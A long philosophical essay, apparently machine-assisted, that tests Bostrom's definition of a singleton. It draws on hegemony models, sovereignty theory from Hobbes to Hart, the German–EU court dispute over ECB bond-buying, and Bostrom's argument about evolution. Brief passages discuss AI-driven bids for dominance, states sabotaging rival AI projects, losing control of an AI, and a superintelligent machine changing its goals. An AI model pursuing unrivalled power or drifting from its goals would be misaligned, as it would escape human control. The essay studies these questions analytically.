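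To work through an example using his rules, suppose a hegemon has 10 units of power and four other states have 4 each. In each round, every state that is fighting spends a tenth of its power, and each unit spent destroys 3 units of the enemy's. If all four states attack together, the hegemon falls to 4.2 units after one round and about 0.4 after two, while the four still have 9 between them. If only two attack, they are almost wiped out after three rounds, but the hegemon is down to 3.7 units, which makes it weaker than either of the two states that stayed out, since each still has 4.

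The hegemon therefore has no single rival at the start, but it survives only if the others fail to combine, and a war against two of them could end its dominance even if it won. Poulshock notes that states have an incentive to let others do the rebelling. This may protect a hegemon for a long time, just as mistrust among subordinates may protect a dictator. But the hegemon would pass the prevention version only if it could prevent a large enough coalition from forming or defeat one that had formed.

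### The restrained hegemon

Monteiro distinguishes two kinds of strategy for the strongest state. It can pursue dominance, either by defending the status quo or by changing it in its own favour, or it can disengage and let other states change the status quo as they like. A hegemon that disengages completely lets others catch up, so it keeps its position only until somebody makes a serious attempt to match it. This distinguishes it from a singleton that leaves its powers unused, such as Bostrom's discreet machine, which would act if something threatened its supremacy.

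Suppose instead that a hegemon acts only against potential rivals. It ignores wars between small countries, overfishing and pollution, but bombs any factory that could make weapons as good as its own. If its intelligence service is good enough, this hegemon satisfies the prevention version. Yet nearly two hundred governments still decide everything else for themselves, and the hegemon may have no way to make them decide differently.

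### The strongest surviving village

A world after a collapse offers an even clearer counterexample to the test. Suppose a plague has killed almost everyone, and the strongest surviving community is a village of three hundred people with a few rifles. The nearest other survivors are small groups of hunters several weeks' walk away. Nobody within reach can threaten the village or interfere with its plans, which are mostly about growing food. But the village controls nothing beyond its fields, and may not even find out if the hunters are wiping out the last herds.

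The village passes the present version of the test but fails the prevention version, because a stronger community could grow up on another continent without the villagers knowing. Requiring prevention would not rule out all such cases, however. Suppose the villagers find a working satellite system and a store of missiles, and destroy any settlement that grows beyond a thousand people. They can now stop every potential rival, but they still can't collect taxes from the hunters, allocate land among them or settle a dispute over a herd.

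Perhaps the villagers could govern by threatening to fire their missiles at anyone who disobeyed. But to enforce a hunting quota, they would have to know who had exceeded it, and satellites that can spot a town may not be able to count the deer each hunter kills. They would need inspectors, records and some way of punishing one hunter without killing everyone near him. With these, they would have Bostrom's second power, effective control over the major features of their domain, as well as his first. So an agency can lack rivals, even through its own actions, and still not be a singleton.

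### Does a power to block make a rival?

The villagers can stop others from becoming strong without being able to govern them. Several states could hold this power over one another. "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, describes such a situation. A state that races for dominance through AI endangers all the others, because it might lose control of its AI or might succeed and use the AI against them. The others may therefore threaten to sabotage the project by covertly disrupting the AI's training or by physically damaging the computers it runs on. If these threats are credible, no state will dare to bid outright for supremacy. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

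None of these states can dominate the world, but each can stop the others from doing so, which is usually much easier. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the second AI can defend itself only after it has become powerful, but a saboteur could act before the leader finished its AI and would not need a comparable one. A state that cannot win the race could therefore be an effective rival to the leader.

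The sabotage arrangement is another case of enforcement without a ruler. It enforces a rule that binds everyone, but it is not a top agency because, like the moral code, it could not decide a new question.

Almost nothing would pass the no-rivals test if every power to block counted as rivalry, since even a smuggler who evades customs thwarts one of the government's plans. The first power Bostrom attributes to a singleton is the ability to prevent threats to its existence and supremacy, so a successful smuggler doesn't count against it. His proviso that nothing could thwart the machine's plans is stricter, and makes sense only if it refers to the most important plans.

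Constitutions also give people the power to block major plans. In Yudkowsky's galactic operating system, changing the rules requires 80% of the vote, so a little over 20% of the voters can prevent any change. When they block a proposal, the system has decided to keep the existing rule and everyone acts on that decision, so these voters aren't its rivals. A saboteur is a rival, because they make a decision impossible to carry out after it has been made. Legislators who vote against a weapons programme are part of the agency that decides on it, but if they lose the vote and blow up the laboratory, they are acting as the agency's rivals.

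A power to block therefore makes its holder a rival if it works from outside the agency's decision procedure, concerns something essential to the agency, and is too strong for the agency to remove. States that can sabotage one another's AI projects meet all three conditions, so their world is multipolar. A lone terrorist who could release a deadly virus would also meet them until the police caught him. A world government that could not catch such terrorists would fail the prevention version of the test, even if it firmly controlled everyone else.

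### Distance

According to Bostrom's note, independent colonies within reach of Earth would prevent a world government from being a singleton, but agencies too far away for any causal contact would not. A signal sent today will never reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light years away, because the universe is expanding. Most places our descendants might settle lie between these extremes, where contact is possible but slow.

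Nothing travels faster than light, so distance sets a minimum delay. The last column below shows how long it would take for news of a rebellion to arrive and for a fleet to reach the rebels, if the fleet left at once and travelled at a tenth of the speed of light.

| Distance from the centre | One-way message | Question and answer | News, then a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star, 4.2 light years | 4.2 years | 8.5 years | 47 years |
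| Across the galaxy, about 100,000 light years | 100,000 years | 200,000 years | 1.1 million years |

A branch becomes independent when it sets its own policy and no longer treats instructions from the centre as binding. A colony at the nearest star would have to handle every emergency by itself, but it could still be bound by the centre's instructions. In the 1790s, a British governor in Sydney had to wait a year or more for an answer from London. He made many decisions alone, but as an official whom London could overrule or recall, and he would have obeyed. A longer delay makes independence more likely, but a colony a hundred light years away could stay loyal, and one on the Moon could become independent.

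An independent branch is a rival only if it can threaten the centre or block its plans, and here the delay matters more directly. Suppose a colony at the nearest star declares independence, and its industry doubles every ten years. By the time a fleet arrives from Earth, the colony will have about 25 times the industry it had when it rebelled. A fleet ten times as strong as the colony was at the time of the rebellion might lose badly. If the colony's industry doubled only every fifty years, it would not quite have doubled when the fleet arrived, and the fleet would probably win. Whether a rival is "within reach" therefore depends partly on how quickly it can grow during the delay.

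A singleton could avoid the delay by stationing loyal forces everywhere in advance. Takahashi considers an agent that places copies of itself in distant regions and coordinates with them by predicting what will happen there. He warns that this would have limits, citing the CAP theorem, a result about computer systems that keep the same data at several sites. When the link between two sites fails, each must either wait for the other, and so be unable to respond, or go ahead alone, and risk ending up with different data. Because signals between stars take years, the copies can't both respond quickly and decide everything together.

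The best solution may be to let local forces stop local threats under standing orders and refer slower questions to the centre. If the forces stayed loyal, a galaxy-wide singleton could pass the prevention version this way. But the forces would be carrying out decisions the centre made up to 100,000 years earlier, and a decision about a new danger would take just as long to reach them. They would also be the only power in their region, so the centre could not respond quickly if they turned against it.

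### Permanence

Bostrom does not seem to treat permanence as part of the definition of a singleton, although popular definitions often add that it prevents threats permanently. In his note, he writes only that a future singleton "might be perpetually stable", and gives conditions under which this could happen, such as surveillance and mind control good enough to prevent internal challenges.

It is better to leave permanence out of the definition. If a world government ruled for a century, stopped every rival in that time and then fell, the world would have been a singleton for that century. If the definition required permanence, nobody could tell whether they were living in a singleton, because the answer would depend on events millions of years later.

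Permanence is also a much stronger claim than supremacy, because any constant risk of losing supremacy, however small, eventually ends it. Suppose a singleton has a 0.1% chance of losing its supremacy in any given year. Its chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and its chance of lasting ten thousand is less than one in twenty thousand. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would have to reduce the yearly risk to about one in 1.4 million.

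A singleton can last forever only if the risk of its ending keeps falling quickly enough. If the risk is 10% in the first century and halves in each century after that, the chance that the singleton never ends is about 81%. The risk might fall in roughly this way, because a singleton with no competitors would have plenty of time to improve its security, but that is a prediction about technology and politics.

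An agency could remain supreme permanently while its values changed. A world republic could elect governments with opposite aims every few years without endangering the republic. A superintelligent machine with no rivals might change its goals after further reflection, or because of an error in copying them. An unrivalled agency may be freer to change its values than a state in a competitive world, where a change that weakened the state could lead to its defeat. An agency might use its power to make its values permanent, but it could have that power without wanting to use it this way.

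A recent objection holds that even a singleton can't escape competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online post from 2026, argues that when agents compete and improve themselves in a rich environment, those whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open have a Darwinian advantage. The discussion of the post extends this argument to a singleton, which has no rivals but would still have to cope with errors, new discoveries, its own descendants and the difficulty of coordinating over interstellar distances. On this view, it must either keep becoming more intelligent or stagnate and break up, after which selection resumes among its parts. The examples given are Rome, the Mongols and the British Empire, each of which supposedly dominated a smaller world and declined anyway.

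These empires are weak evidence about an agency that could stop every rival that began to arise, because none of them had that ability. Rome fought Persia for centuries, and Britain faced France and later Germany. The choice between growth and decay also leaves out a third possibility, in which an agency stays just competent enough to keep its parts in order and does not try to do more.

The objection is stronger as a warning about slow change, because selection can act on the parts of a singleton while the whole is still intact. Suppose one ministry of a world government starts with 1% of the budget and grows 1% a year faster than all the others combined. It will control half the budget after about 460 years. It never rebels, and in most years the change is too small to seem like a threat. A singleton that could defeat any army might still lose its supremacy this way, unless it also tracked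 which of its parts were growing and was willing to cut them back.

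## What counts as the highest level of decision

Bostrom's definition requires that a world's decisions form a hierarchy and that we can tell who is at the top. This could be hard to tell if a ministry slowly took over a world government's budget. The ministry would still be subordinate to the government on paper, but in practice it might decide what the government could afford to do.

In the simplest hierarchy, some bodies can overturn the decisions of others. For example, a city can overturn a school's decision, and a parliament can overturn the city's. We can start with any body and keep moving to one that can overturn its decisions. If there are finitely many bodies and we never return to one we have already passed, we eventually reach a body with final authority, meaning that no other body can overturn its decisions.

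But different starting points may lead to different bodies, in which case the world has several highest bodies. The chain of authority may also form a circle. Suppose a court can strike down a parliament's laws, the parliament can reverse a referendum, and the voters can dismiss the judges by referendum. Then none of the three has final authority.

### What it means to be part of an agency

Technically Exists' *Outlining the opposite of a singleton* (2018), a blog post that builds on Bostrom's idea, defines a highest-level agency as one that is "not part of any higher-level agency". Agencies can combine into a new agency one level above them, as cells combine into an animal. In a singleton, only one agency is at the highest level, and all the others are part of it. The post treats any organisation as an agency one level above its members, but it does not count an economy or other loose coordination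 as an agency.

The definition works well for animals, since a liver cell belongs to one body and can't leave it. Germany, however, belongs to the European Union, NATO, the United Nations and the Universal Postal Union. If each of these is an agency one level above its members, Germany is not a highest-level agency, and neither is the United States, China or any other great power, since they all belong to the UN. The UN would be at the highest level because it belongs to nothing larger, and so would NATO, which is not part of the UN. The world would then have many highest-level agencies.

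Bostrom's discreet machine causes the opposite problem. The people who live under it don't help it think or act, so they are not parts of it as cells are parts of an animal. By this definition, their governments could also be highest-level agencies, and the world would not be a singleton, although Bostrom says it is.

We could say instead that one agency is part of another if the other's decisions override its own. This gives better answers, since the machine can override anyone and the Postal Union can't override China on anything important. But "part" now means "subordinate", and we still need to know what makes one agency subordinate to another. Political philosophers have argued about this for centuries under the name of sovereignty.

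### Hobbes and Austin on the sovereign

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that a commonwealth must have one sovereign, either a person or an assembly, and that dividing the sovereign's powers destroys them. One reason is that the powers depend on one another. A ruler who gives up the army can't enforce the judgments of the courts, and a ruler who gives up taxation can't pay the army. Hobbes also argued that binding the sovereign by law leads to a regress, because somebody would have to judge whether the sovereign had broken the law. That judge would then be the real sovereign, unless the law bound the judge too, in which case a second judge would have to judge the first, and so on without end.

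Hobbes blamed the English Civil War on a widespread belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons shared the powers of government. In 1642 the king and Parliament each claimed command of the militia, and they were fighting within months.

The English legal theorist John Austin tried to define the sovereign by what we can observe. In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), he defined it as a person or body that most of a society habitually obeys and that does not habitually obey anyone else. He thought that every society with law has such a sovereign, and that no law can limit it. On this view, we could find out whether the world was a singleton by recording who obeys whom and checking whether there is a person or body that everyone obeys.

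### Hart's objections

In *Sovereign and Subject*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejects each of Austin's premises. He begins with the idea that habits of obedience can explain authority. Suppose a king, Rex, has ruled for many years and his people habitually obey him. Rex dies, and his son, Rex II, issues an order. Nobody has a habit of obeying the son yet, so on Austin's theory his order is not law, and the country has no lawmaker until a new habit forms.

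In a normal monarchy, a new king's first order is law at once, because people already accept a rule that the eldest child succeeds. Hart distinguishes such a rule from a habit because people treat a rule as a standard and think it fair to criticise anyone who breaks it. Where the rule is that men must bare their heads in church, for example, a man who keeps his hat on is open to criticism. Nobody criticises those who stay at home when most of the town goes to the cinema on Saturdays, because that is only a habit.

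Habit also fails to explain why old laws remain in force. In 1944 an English court convicted a woman of fortune-telling under the Witchcraft Act of 1735, although by then nobody habitually obeyed George II. Hobbes held that an old law gets its force from the present sovereign, who allows it to continue. Hart replies that English courts apply an unrepealed Victorian statute, and disregard one repealed under Edward VII, without asking what the present Parliament tacitly wants. They rely on a rule about which past acts still count as law.

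Pomona College's course notes *Austin on sovereignty* describe a defence in which people habitually obey the office of king rather than the man, so the habit could survive Rex's death. The notes conclude that anyone who uses this defence has to accept Hart's point, because we need a rule to tell us who holds the office. A world government would face the same problem every time its leaders changed. If people obeyed only one dictator personally, the world could stop being a singleton when that dictator died.

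Austin's second premise was that no law can limit the sovereign. Hart imagines a kingdom where everyone accepts a rule that the king, Rex, can't imprison people without trial. If Rex orders this anyway, the courts treat the order as void. He has failed to make a law, much as someone who signs a will without witnesses fails to make a valid will. He has not disobeyed anyone, and there may be nobody above him.

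Hart therefore separates being supreme from being unlimited. Rex is the supreme lawmaker if he can repeal anyone else's laws, even if there are some laws he can't make. Likewise, a world republic with a bill of rights could be at the highest level of decision. This distinction weakens Hobbes's regress, because judges who can only declare an order void don't govern the country. It doesn't remove the regress completely, since judges with the last word on what the limits mean can sometimes extend their own power.

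Hart also supposes that Rex habitually obeys Tyrannus, the king next door, and holds that Rex's orders can still be the supreme law of an independent legal system. That is reasonable for classifying legal systems. But if Rex does whatever Tyrannus tells him, Tyrannus makes the decisions for both countries, and a world consisting of their two kingdoms would have one decision-maker and two legal systems.

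The third premise was that every legal system has a sovereign. The American Constitution limits what Congress can do, so Austin said that the electorate was sovereign instead. Hart points out that if all adults can vote, most of the society is then in the habit of obeying itself, so the same people are both the ruler who gives orders and the subjects who obey them, whom Austin had started by separating.

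A crowd becomes an electorate only by following rules about who may vote and how, so the electorate can't have ordered those rules into existence. A defender could say that people obey as individuals what they decide as voters, but that wouldn't account for these rules. Voters also can't remove some limits. For example, the American Constitution bars any amendment that would take away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent.

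### Can a rule be an agency?

In *The Foundations of a Legal System*, a later chapter of the same book, Hart replaces the sovereign with a "rule of recognition", a shared rule that officials use to identify valid law. For example, a by-law of Oxfordshire County Council is valid because a minister's order gave the council power to make it. The order is valid because a statute gave the minister that power, and the statute is valid under the rule that whatever the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. No further rule makes that rule valid. Hart compares it to the metal bar in Paris that defined the metre, which nobody could check for accuracy against anything else.

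The rule exists because officials use it. A legal system exists only if its officials accept the rule as a common standard and most people obey the laws it identifies. Ordinary citizens may obey out of fear, without knowing what the rule is.

A rule can be at the top of a legal system, but it can't be the top agency of a world order. A rule of recognition has no aims and can't notice a new virus, so it doesn't meet List and Pettit's conditions for an agent. It can, however, allow several bodies to act as one agency. The American president, Congress and courts can each block the others in some ways, and none is superior in everything. They can still make decisions for the whole country because their officials agree about what counts as a valid law, order or judgment. The agency is the officials acting together under the rule. Even the circle of court, parliament and voters could work if they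 all accepted a rule about when each has the last word.

Officials may also stop agreeing on the rule. In South Africa in the 1950s, the courts struck down a law that removed mixed-race voters from the common electoral roll, because Parliament had not passed it by the special procedure the constitution required. Parliament then created a special court to reverse such judgments. The special court did so, and the ordinary courts declared it invalid. Hart observes that this could have gone on endlessly, with each side cancelling the other's acts. The government gave up the attempt and later enlarged the Senate to get the majority it needed.

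Most of the legal system worked as usual during the dispute. Hart thinks it misleading to say the system had ceased to exist, and prefers to call the case abnormal. South Africa still had one government on matters like taxes and theft, but its officials had no common way to decide who could vote.

### Two courts and a bond programme

The European Union's Court of Justice and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court disagree about which of them has the last word. In 2015 the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets monetary policy for the countries that use the euro, began buying government bonds to raise inflation to just under 2%. By November 2019 it held about €2.1 trillion of them under this programme. Complainants told the German court that the programme exceeded the powers the member states had given the ECB. The German court asked for the opinion of the Court of Justice, which ruled in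 December 2018 that the programme was lawful.

On 5 May 2020 the German court refused to follow that ruling. According to the German Federal Constitutional Court's press release *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the Court of Justice had not properly examined whether the programme's wider economic effects, such as losses for savers, were proportionate to its aim. The German judges concluded that the ruling exceeded the Court of Justice's powers and did not bind them. They gave the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, up to three months to stop taking part in the programme unless the ECB showed it was proportionate. Verfassungsblog's *A Matter of Principle* (2021) notes that the German court had never before declared a Court of Justice ruling not binding on Germany.

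The German Federal Constitutional Court recognised that EU law might not apply uniformly if every member state's courts could readily judge the validity of EU acts. It also recognised that if those courts could never do so, the EU's institutions could expand their own powers by reinterpreting the treaties, even though the member states were still the "Masters of the Treaties".

Three days later, the Court of Justice replied in its *Statement Following The Judgment Of The German Constitutional Court* (2020) that it alone could rule that an act of an EU institution was contrary to EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said that the final word on EU law "is always spoken in Luxembourg", where the Court of Justice sits.

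Each court's position was consistent. If EU law is supreme, the court that the treaties created to interpret it has the final say. If EU law applies in Germany only because the German constitution allows it, German judges can decide how far that permission extends. In Hart's terms, the two courts used different rules of recognition, and no court ranked above both.

The dispute over the bonds ended without settling this. The ECB adopted two decisions on proportionality in early June 2020, and the Bundesbank passed some confidential documents to the German finance ministry, which forwarded them to parliament. On 2 July the German parliament resolved that the ECB had met the court's requirements. Some complainants disagreed and asked the court to enforce its judgment. As the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution* (2021) explains, the judges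 refused, partly because the government and parliament had wide discretion in how to comply.

The Commission began legal proceedings against Germany in June 2021 and closed them in December. By then, the German government had formally recognised that decisions of the Court of Justice were final and binding, and had promised to use all means at its disposal to prevent a repetition. The judges of its constitutional court did not withdraw their claim. Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well*, calls the government's commitments a complete disavowal of the 2020 judgment, but points out that the government has limited means of restraining the constitutional court.

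If the ECB had refused to explain further, the Bundesbank would have had to choose between the two courts. We can't infer from what happened which it would have chosen, because the ECB's decisions allowed it to satisfy both.

Similar conflicts have continued elsewhere in the EU. *Kangaroo Courts and EU Law* (Jaraczewski and Pech, 2026) discusses a judgment in which the Court of Justice held that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal no longer qualified as an independent tribunal established by law. This went further than claiming to outrank the Tribunal, because the Court denied that it was a proper court. According to *Nobody Called Karlsruhe Captured* (Pîrvulescu, 2026), two politicians asked the Commission in August 2026 to make a €770 million payment to Romania depend on what happened to a national statute, a week after Romania's Constitutional Court had ruled on it. Such financial pressure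 might change what Romania does without settling which court is supreme.

### The American union before 1861

The early United States had a similar disagreement, but its member states also had armed forces. Deudney (1995) argues in *The Philadelphian system* that the American union of 1787 to 1861 was a "negarchy", a third kind of order distinct from both an anarchy of independent states and a hierarchy under one ruler. In Deudney's view, the union was not a real state, partly because it lacked a monopoly of legitimate violence, Weber's criterion for a state. But the member states had too little autonomy to form a system of separate countries.

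Congress could call the state militias into national service, but the states trained them and appointed their officers. When President James Madison called for militia in the War of 1812 against Britain, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused, arguing that the constitutional conditions for a call had not been met. In 1827, twelve years after the war ended, the Supreme Court ruled that the president alone could judge whether those conditions had been met.

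In 1832 South Carolina declared two federal tariffs void within its borders. President Andrew Jackson replied that no state had the power to do this, and threatened to use force. Congress then authorised force but also lowered the tariffs. South Carolina withdrew its declaration, but declared the law authorising force void. As in the European dispute, the two sides settled the practical question but kept their incompatible views about who had final authority.

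They could not settle secession in this way, because Congress could lower a tariff halfway but a state was either in the union or out of it. Some Americans thought the states had made a compact and could withdraw from it, while others thought the Constitution had created a permanent union. The national army had only about 16,000 men in 1860. After fighting began in April 1861, President Lincoln called for 75,000 militia, and four more states left the union rather than supply troops against the seven that had already seceded.

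Before the war, the union was a single agency for most purposes, but its officials had no shared rule for deciding whether a state could leave. Deudney's third category is useful because we would miss this gap if we had to call the union either one state or many.

### Legal finality and the ability to prevail

A body has legal finality if no other body has the authority to overturn its decisions. It has the ability to prevail if it can get its decisions carried out when others resist. In 1869 the US Supreme Court ruled that secession had been legally void all along. The ruling was legally final, but it came four years after the Union army had won the war. From 1861 to 1865 the Confederacy taxed and conscripted people regardless of the law. Hart allows both descriptions, since a restored legal system can treat its authority as unbroken even if it had no effect in part of the country for years.

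The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in 1922 that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception, an emergency in which normal law no longer applies. His argument is somewhat persuasive, because officials can avoid asking who has the last word in quiet times, as Germany and the EU mostly did, and only a crisis makes them choose.

But the ability to prevail in a crisis is not enough to make a group the top agency. If an army could overthrow its parliament but never tries, the parliament still decides on taxes and treaties, and the soldiers carry out its orders. An army's strength also depends partly on whom its soldiers regard as having legal authority. Robert E. Lee, a colonel in the US Army, resigned after Virginia voted to secede and took command of the state's forces. Many other officers faced the same choice, and their beliefs about the law helped determine how strong each side was.

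For Bostrom's purposes, the best candidate for the highest level is the agency whose decisions officials and armed forces would generally follow if another body contradicted them. Legal finality is evidence that an agency has this position, and often a cause of it, but a court whose rulings nobody carries out doesn't make the world's decisions. Some worlds will have no clear highest level. In 1859, the answer depended on which state the officials were in and what the question was.

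### A federation whose members may leave

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two old proposals that differ on whether members of a federation could leave. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed an irrevocable alliance of European princes, with a congress to judge their disputes. All the members would take up arms against any prince who defied the congress. Kant thought a voluntary federation was more realistic for the time being, and that it should not acquire the powers of a state.

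Suppose every country joins a world federation and obeys its decisions, but any member may leave. The federation's power over each member then depends on how much that member would lose by leaving. If membership is worth 10 units a year to most countries but only 3 to the strongest, charging everyone the same annual fee of more than 3 would give the strongest a reason to leave. The federation could charge the others more, but the strongest country would still have a great deal of influence over any rule that applied to everyone.

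What a country may do after it leaves matters most. If it can build whatever weapons it likes, the federation has no lawful way to stop a rival from emerging and so fails the prevention version of the no-rivals test. If former members must still accept weapons inspections and a few other basic rules, they have left only some of the federation's institutions, and the body that makes and enforces those rules still has authority over them. A notice period would give the federation some time to act, but a country planning a ten-year weapons programme could easily wait out two years of notice.

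A legal right to leave may also mean little. The Soviet constitution gave each republic the right to secede, but for decades no republic could have used it. The American Constitution contained no such right, and eleven states seceded anyway. To decide whether a federation is at the highest level, we need to know both what its charter allows and what its other members and armed forces would do if one member tried to leave.

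### A different final authority for each subject

A world could also divide final authority by subject, with separate bodies for health, trade and security. The medieval poet Dante argued that when two equal rulers disagree, there must be a third with authority over both, and that the world therefore needs a supreme judge. But he also gave the emperor authority over worldly affairs and the pope over religious ones, with neither subordinate to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought God's will required them to cooperate. His argument about equal rulers suggests that they would have needed a judge if they disagreed about whether a question was religious.

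Most major questions involve more than one subject. During an epidemic, the health authority might order a port to close while the trade authority orders it to stay open. Each would have the last word within its own subject, so the harbour master would have two valid orders. Five authorities have ten pairs that could conflict in this way, and twenty have 190. Hobbes's point about dependence also applies, because the security authority can't do much if another body controls its budget.

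The bond dispute was a conflict of this kind. The EU had authority over monetary policy, and the member states kept most of their authority over economic policy, but buying €2 trillion of bonds affected both. Whoever decided where monetary policy ended and economic policy began would therefore have some control over both.

Separate authorities can work well for a long time if they are willing to bargain, and many federal countries rely on this. They could form a single agency if they had a procedure for settling conflicts and all acted on the results, like ministries in one government. Otherwise, the world would have several agencies at the highest level, each responsible for its own subject, and would be multipolar even if those agencies rarely quarrelled.

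One solution would be a court that had the final say on which authority dealt with each question but made no health or trade policy itself. If it could assign a new virus to the health authority within a day, and the trade authority then opened or closed its ports as instructed, the court and the authorities together would be a single agency. A court that could only interpret a fixed list of subjects would have the same weakness as a code that nobody can amend.

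## Unity as the ability to solve global coordination problems

A world republic, a self-enforcing moral code and a nearly invisible machine might all be able to prevent arms races. Bostrom thought that intelligent species able to solve global coordination problems might eventually develop very differently from species without this ability. He therefore wanted one concept for such different structures and called the ability their essential property. Under the coordination test, a world order has one top agency if it has this ability.

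### The argument from evolution

The problem that most clearly seems to need a singleton comes from Bostrom's 2004 essay on human evolution. He imagines a future in which human minds run on computers and can rent specialised modules for arithmetic, language or even decision-making. Minds that rent these modules work more efficiently than minds that do everything themselves. Eventually the economy might consist only of modules, none of them conscious. In another scenario the workers are conscious but never stop working, because anyone who takes time off to dance or make jokes produces less.

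Bostrom calls minds that keep consciousness and its pleasures "eudaemonic". His argument has three premises.

1. Under free competition, eudaemonic agents lose ground to agents that devote everything to growth.
2. A local power that protects its eudaemonic agents becomes less productive, so it loses ground to rival powers that don't.
3. Only an agency without outside competitors can escape this pressure.

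Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. It would not have to ban the growth-maximisers, and he thinks a ban would be very hard because they could arise from new combinations of modules or from ordinary learning. He suggests taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it is most useful.

To see how the second premise works, suppose two powers start out equal, and one spends so much on protecting eudaemonic life that it grows by 2% a year instead of 3%. It will have 27% of their combined wealth after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. If resources last, it will by then be about 20,000 times richer than when it started, so a shrinking share doesn't have to mean dying out. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the growth-maximisers would have used up resources that could have supported better lives.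 He also doubts that the smaller power could defend its property forever, and it might abandon its policy early if it foresaw its decline.

Bostrom says we have no strong reason to think either that evolution will take such a course by default or that it won't.

### Do valued ways of life lose?

Something similar may have happened when farming replaced hunting and gathering. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when they fought hunter-gatherers over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Most people would probably not have chosen the change, but nobody was in a position to choose for humanity.

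Today many countries keep practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. Assadi suspects this freedom could be temporary. Technology has been changing too quickly for the most competitive institutions to spread everywhere, but they might if progress slowed.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano rejects the first premise. In *Why might the future be good* (2013), he argues that anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever they want the resources for. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people will expand as eagerly as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself. Selection would then favour patience over selfishness, much as patient investors end up with most of the wealth. Christiano thinks this hasn't happened before because animals plan badly and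 people can't reliably pass on their values, though machines might do better at both.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that the stable, far-sighted systems humans manage to build might be too inefficient to survive competition with other designs. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during a transition to machine intelligence, though he expected people to handle it.

Even if Christiano is right, a patient civilisation may keep its plan for a good life but never carry it out. Two civilisations that each put off enjoyment until the other stops competing may wait indefinitely. The plan works only if the competition ends, for example because all the reachable territory has owners who can defend it.

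### Could a few powers agree instead?

Assadi describes two alternatives to a world government, one of which is a strong advantage for defence. For example, the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean could go on hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. A power with impregnable borders could let its rivals outgrow it, which weakens the second premise, but it would still lose the competition for anything outside those borders.

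The other alternative is an agreement. Suppose three powers control the world, and each is willing to protect eudaemonic minds if the others do too. They could all impose the same tax on outsourcing, inspect one another, and retaliate against cheating. None would fall behind, and all three would remain independent.

Bostrom's essay has an answer to this, since he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. But if we count every arrangement that restrains evolution as a singleton, the claim that only a singleton can restrain evolution becomes true by definition. For the claim to be substantial, we need another way to tell whether the three powers are one agency.

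Whether the powers have a decision procedure is a better guide. A treaty that fixed the tax rate forever would have the same weakness as a moral code that nobody can amend, because the tax would probably stop working as minds evolved. If the powers set up a council that can change the rate, and all obey it, they have a common agency at least for this tax. Bostrom's argument supports something like the council, but doesn't show that the council must also control trade or fishing.

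In practice, it may be hard to tell whether a world order is unified. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, its loose first constitution, and says the same doubt would arise about a similar confederation covering the world.

### A singleton for evolution and nothing else

In October 2014, diegocaleiro proposed an even narrower singleton in Katja Grace's reading group, one that would counter abrupt changes in evolution "and nothing else". It would still keep the most efficient clans from taking over, and so might protect happiness and consciousness, but it would need much less power than world domination requires.

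Christiano questioned what such a singleton would mean and replied that it would not be very important, because he thinks selection doesn't threaten altruistic values.

His doubt about the meaning is reasonable even if we accept Bostrom's view of evolution. Selection among computer minds would depend on what they earn, what they own, how often they copy themselves and who can rob them. An agency that could adjust all of these would control most of the economy. Even if it used this power only to restrain evolution, it would be hard to say what it couldn't do. A weaker agency that could ban only a few dangerous kinds of mind would be easier to describe, but it might not restrain evolution for long.

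One could also object that solving global coordination problems requires neither taxation nor control of territory, both of which Bostrom lists among a singleton's powers. An international body might be able to find and close laboratories making a deadly microbe, even while its members fought each other with ordinary weapons. Conversely, the medieval Church collected tithes across kingdoms that were often at war, so a body can collect something like a tax in places it doesn't rule.

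This objection holds for some problems but not others. Bostrom's remedy for harmful evolution is a tax, and preventing a wasteful race to colonise space requires deciding who gets which territory. The powers he lists suit the problems he has in mind, but a world that faced only the danger from microbes could manage without them.

### What would count as passing?

Bostrom gives examples of major problems but no criterion for what counts as major. If only threats of extinction count, a body that controlled a few weapons might pass the test. If trade barriers count too, as his 2014 examples suggest, the body would need far more authority.

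Which coordination problems a world faces also depends on its technology and on what people want. Nobody in 1700 could have damaged the ozone layer, and overfishing is a coordination problem only if the people fishing would prefer to have more fish left. A world could therefore meet the criterion just because it faced no problems, so the criterion should also cover problems that could realistically arise.

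The word "ability" causes more trouble. If all governments wanted to end overfishing and trusted one another to stop, it would end. In that sense humanity can already solve the problem, and the present world would pass the test. Bostrom must mean the stronger claim that some agency would succeed if it tried. But we would have to identify that agency before applying the test, so we can't use the test to determine what makes an agency single.

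On this reading, an agency qualifies even if it never uses its ability. For example, a world republic might allow overfishing because its voters prefer cheap fish. It is still able to solve the problem if those voters could adopt quotas next year and expect the fleets to obey.

If the test were results rather than ability, a world could pass by luck. Suppose independent states have a 90% chance of solving each major problem, and each success is independent of the others. They have about a 12% chance of solving twenty in a row. We should still expect a world that did so to fail on one in ten future problems.

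### Shared moral aims that nobody funds

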